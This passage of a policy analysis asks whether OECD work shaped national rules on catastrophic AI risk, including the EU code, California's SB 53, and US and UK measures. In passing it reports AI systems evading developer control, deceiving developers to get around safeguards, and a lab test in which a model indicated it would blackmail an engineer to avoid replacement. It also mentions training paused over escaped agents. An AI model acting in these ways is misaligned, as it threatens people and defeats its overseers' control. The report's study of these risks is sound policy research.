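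Any OECD influence on the code more likely came through the people who wrote it. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote its safety chapter, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, had taken part in the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, and Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair, worked with him on the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio could have brought ideas from the OECD to Brussels, but he already knew about loss of control, having warned about it publicly before he joined the OECD group.

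### California's catastrophic-risk threshold

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

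The law does what no OECD document has done and puts numbers on catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
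- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A company may release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and addresses such risks. It must follow that framework and may not make materially false statements about the danger.

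SB 53 only partly passes the tests. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" in the words of AB 2885, so the definition comes indirectly from the OECD. The threshold does not come from the OECD, which opened its consultation on risk thresholds in July 2024. By April of that year, California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on catastrophic harm by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and appointed a group of experts to recommend something better.

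*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of Newsom's experts. Its explanation of the risks relies heavily on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk wasting effort if they act early and being unprepared if they wait. It also describes laboratory tests, including one in which a model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The analysis does not credit the OECD as a source.

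Domestic bargaining explains much of the rest. After business groups objected, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue limit for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. An OECD paper could have suggested an idea to California legislators, but it could not have decided these compromises.

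The law's rules on incidents also differ from the OECD's classification. A developer must report a loss of control to the state's emergency office if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This second kind of event must be reported even if nobody is hurt, in which case the OECD would call it a hazard. The law's definition contains neither the word "hazard" nor the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead" to harm, which suggests that California did not borrow it from the OECD.

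OECD work could still affect California's SB 53. Large developers must explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. From 2027, the state's technology department must also recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, taking into account thresholds used in international standards. If the OECD agreed on a threshold, the department would have a legal reason to consider it.

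### Japan, South Korea and Canada

These three countries belong to the OECD, so their governments helped write the texts they might appear to borrow from. Japan also led the G7 when the group started the Hiroshima Process. Its 2025 AI law describes AI as technology that artificially replaces human abilities such as reasoning and judgment, rather than using the OECD's definition. A year earlier, the OECD's blog post had included Japan among the countries adopting its definitions, perhaps because of other Japanese documents. The law contains no specific duty on loss of control.

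South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a definition closer to the OECD's. It describes an AI system as one that has varying levels of autonomy and infers outputs that influence real or virtual environments. The EU AI Act has almost the same definition, however, so Korean legislators could have taken it from there. The Korean act also imposes safety duties for systems trained with large amounts of computing power. The EU had set a computing threshold before the OECD began its consultation, and the Seoul summit had also dealt with thresholds.

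In 2023, the Canadian government offered to align the definition of AI in its AI bill with the OECD's. The bill lapsed in January 2025, so there is no statute in which to assess the OECD's influence.

### American and British measures in 2026

The US government acted quickly on advanced AI in 2026, with little visible OECD influence. In June an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the result amounted to licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

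OECD experts had discussed testing for dangerous capabilities since 2023, but so had the companies that made commitments at the White House. The Information reported in November that the administration had declined to release information about the access arrangement, so nobody outside the government can compare its wording with OECD texts.

A jump in what AI could do is a more likely cause. In April, Anthropic had limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Export controls are a national security tool, and the OECD's own staff had described national security as outside its remit.

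President Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The experts in the OECD's 2024 survey on thresholds had also favored outside auditors. But outside audits were also part of SB 1047, and they are an obvious remedy when people do not trust companies to check themselves. The accord also came within days of OpenAI's pause in training over escaped agents. The timing does not prove that the pause led to the accord, but the pause is at least as good an explanation as the OECD survey.

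On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He is worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

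The OECD has relevant work on nearly all of these subjects, including a clause on overriding AI systems and a common form for reporting incidents. The G20 also took its AI principles from the OECD in 2019. If the compact reuses the override clause or the incident classes, that will be the first good evidence that OECD work on severe risks shaped a major political agreement. The compact is still only a proposal, and no one is known to have publicly credited the OECD for it or for any of the American measures.

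### Results and rival sources

| Case | Was the OECD first? | Is the wording the OECD's? | Do officials credit the OECD? | Is there a better rival? | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the EU AI Act | Yes, by weeks | Yes, nearly all of it | Yes | No | Strong |
| Definition in SB 53 | Yes | Yes, through AB 2885 | Yes, for AB 2885 | No | Strong but second-hand |
| Definition in South Korea's act | Yes | Largely | Not known | Possibly the EU AI Act | Probable |
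| Definition in Japan's act | Yes | No | Not known | Not needed | None visible |
| Canada's AI bill | Yes | Proposed, not enacted | Yes, for the proposal | No | On a failed bill only |
| Self-replication in recital 110 | No | No, the G7's | No | Hiroshima Code | Indirect at most |
| Loss of control in the EU code | In discussions only | No | Not known | Bletchley, the AI Act, the Safety Report | Possible through individuals |
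| Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | No | No | No | SB 1047, the state's experts, the Safety Report | None visible |
| US access arrangement and export controls | In discussions only | Cannot be compared | Not known | Jump in hacking ability | None visible |
| White House accord | In a survey | No distinctive match | Not known | Incidents, company pledges | None visible |
| British call for human control | Yes, on overriding AI | No distinctive match | Not known | Fear of self-improving AI | Too early to judge |

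Governments generally took a definition from the OECD but found their language on extreme dangers elsewhere, most often at the summits. The Bletchley summit had the advantage over the OECD of dealing with a single subject, bringing political leaders together with the companies that build advanced AI, and including China. Its declaration also gave officials a phrase about control that was safe to put into a law because 28 governments had already accepted it.

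The summits also influenced the OECD's override clause and its consultation on thresholds. In its comments to the UN, the OECD described the summits and the *International AI Safety Report* as credible ways to watch for new risks, and stressed that other work should complement them. AIGO delegates had considered these comments at two meetings, so governments evidently did not expect the OECD to lead on this subject.

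The *International AI Safety Report* matters most as a source of evidence. It does not recommend policies, so legislatures can easily cite it but must decide for themselves what to do. At a panel in New Delhi, recorded in Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio suggested that scientists could help by setting out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them. The OECD is well suited to do this, and attempted it with its 2024 list of ten policy priorities.

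National AI safety institutes give governments their own evidence. The British institute tests models before and after release and has published its testing software for others to use. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he cited the American institute's work on national security risks as an example of policy based on evidence. Governments that can ask an institute about a particular model have less need of international surveys about models in general.

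The duties in SB 53 are closer to company practice than to any government text. According to its findings, the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators it would formalize what many developers were already doing. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law.

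Incidents and new capabilities explain the timing of government action better than its content. They can make a president act in June instead of the following year, but an official who has to draft an order in a hurry will use ideas that already exist. Earlier work by the OECD or anyone else could therefore influence the order without any record of it.

### The case for indirect influence

The four tests may be too strict for an organization that works mainly by getting officials to talk to each other. The national officials in AIGO spend years comparing laws, commenting on drafts and hearing experts disagree about artificial general intelligence. One of them might then ask a ministry at home how it would shut down an AI agent that handles benefit payments, and the ministry might add a backup system to its contract. The OECD would then have changed policy, even though no law mentions it and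 the official may have forgotten where the question came from.

Some ideas may also have spread through the OECD's definition of AI. The OECD made a seemingly technical change, replacing "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones. California's analyst on AB 2885 told legislators that some definitions limit AI to goals set by people, while others acknowledge that certain systems can determine their own. The idea that a system can determine its own goals is close to the starting point of the argument about misalignment. Legislators adopted the broader kind of definition, with no registered opposition, in a bill unrelated to catastrophic risk. This does not show that they were thinking about loss of control, or that the definition made them more willing to vote for SB 53 a year later.

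The OECD could also have influenced its rivals. Its representatives took part in the discussions at Bletchley, according to *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, an account by the British aerospace trade group ADS. Bengio and colleagues also drew on the OECD's scenarios for 2030. If the OECD shaped what these rivals wrote, and their work shaped national laws, the test of rivals would attribute the OECD's influence entirely to them.

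However, the same facts fit a simpler explanation, which is that a small group of specialists worried about extreme risks went wherever governments would listen. The Future of Life Institute, which had a representative at the OECD's 2022 workshop, supported SB 53, as did the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell directs. Both organizations would probably have made the same arguments in California even if the OECD had never held a meeting on the subject. When the same people advise several bodies, similar ideas will appear in all of them, whether or not the bodies influence one another.

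Comparing countries does not show whether the OECD's work on AI safety led to national laws. Officials from governments that already care about the subject are more likely to volunteer for that work, so a link between attendance and later laws could reflect the governments' existing concern rather than the OECD's influence. The effect of the 2024 merger with the Global Partnership on AI is also hard to isolate, even though it brought in countries such as India at a known date, because the summits, the *International AI Safety Report* and a series of much more capable models reached those countries at about the same time.

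Better evidence would have to come from inside governments. Early drafts of a law could contain an OECD phrase that was later removed, and officials could say in interviews which documents they had consulted. Researchers could also look for an unusual OECD term, such as "serious hazard", in national rules on reporting AI incidents. The case for indirect influence would be much stronger if the term appeared in several countries soon after their officials had worked on the OECD's incident framework, but not in similar countries that took no part.
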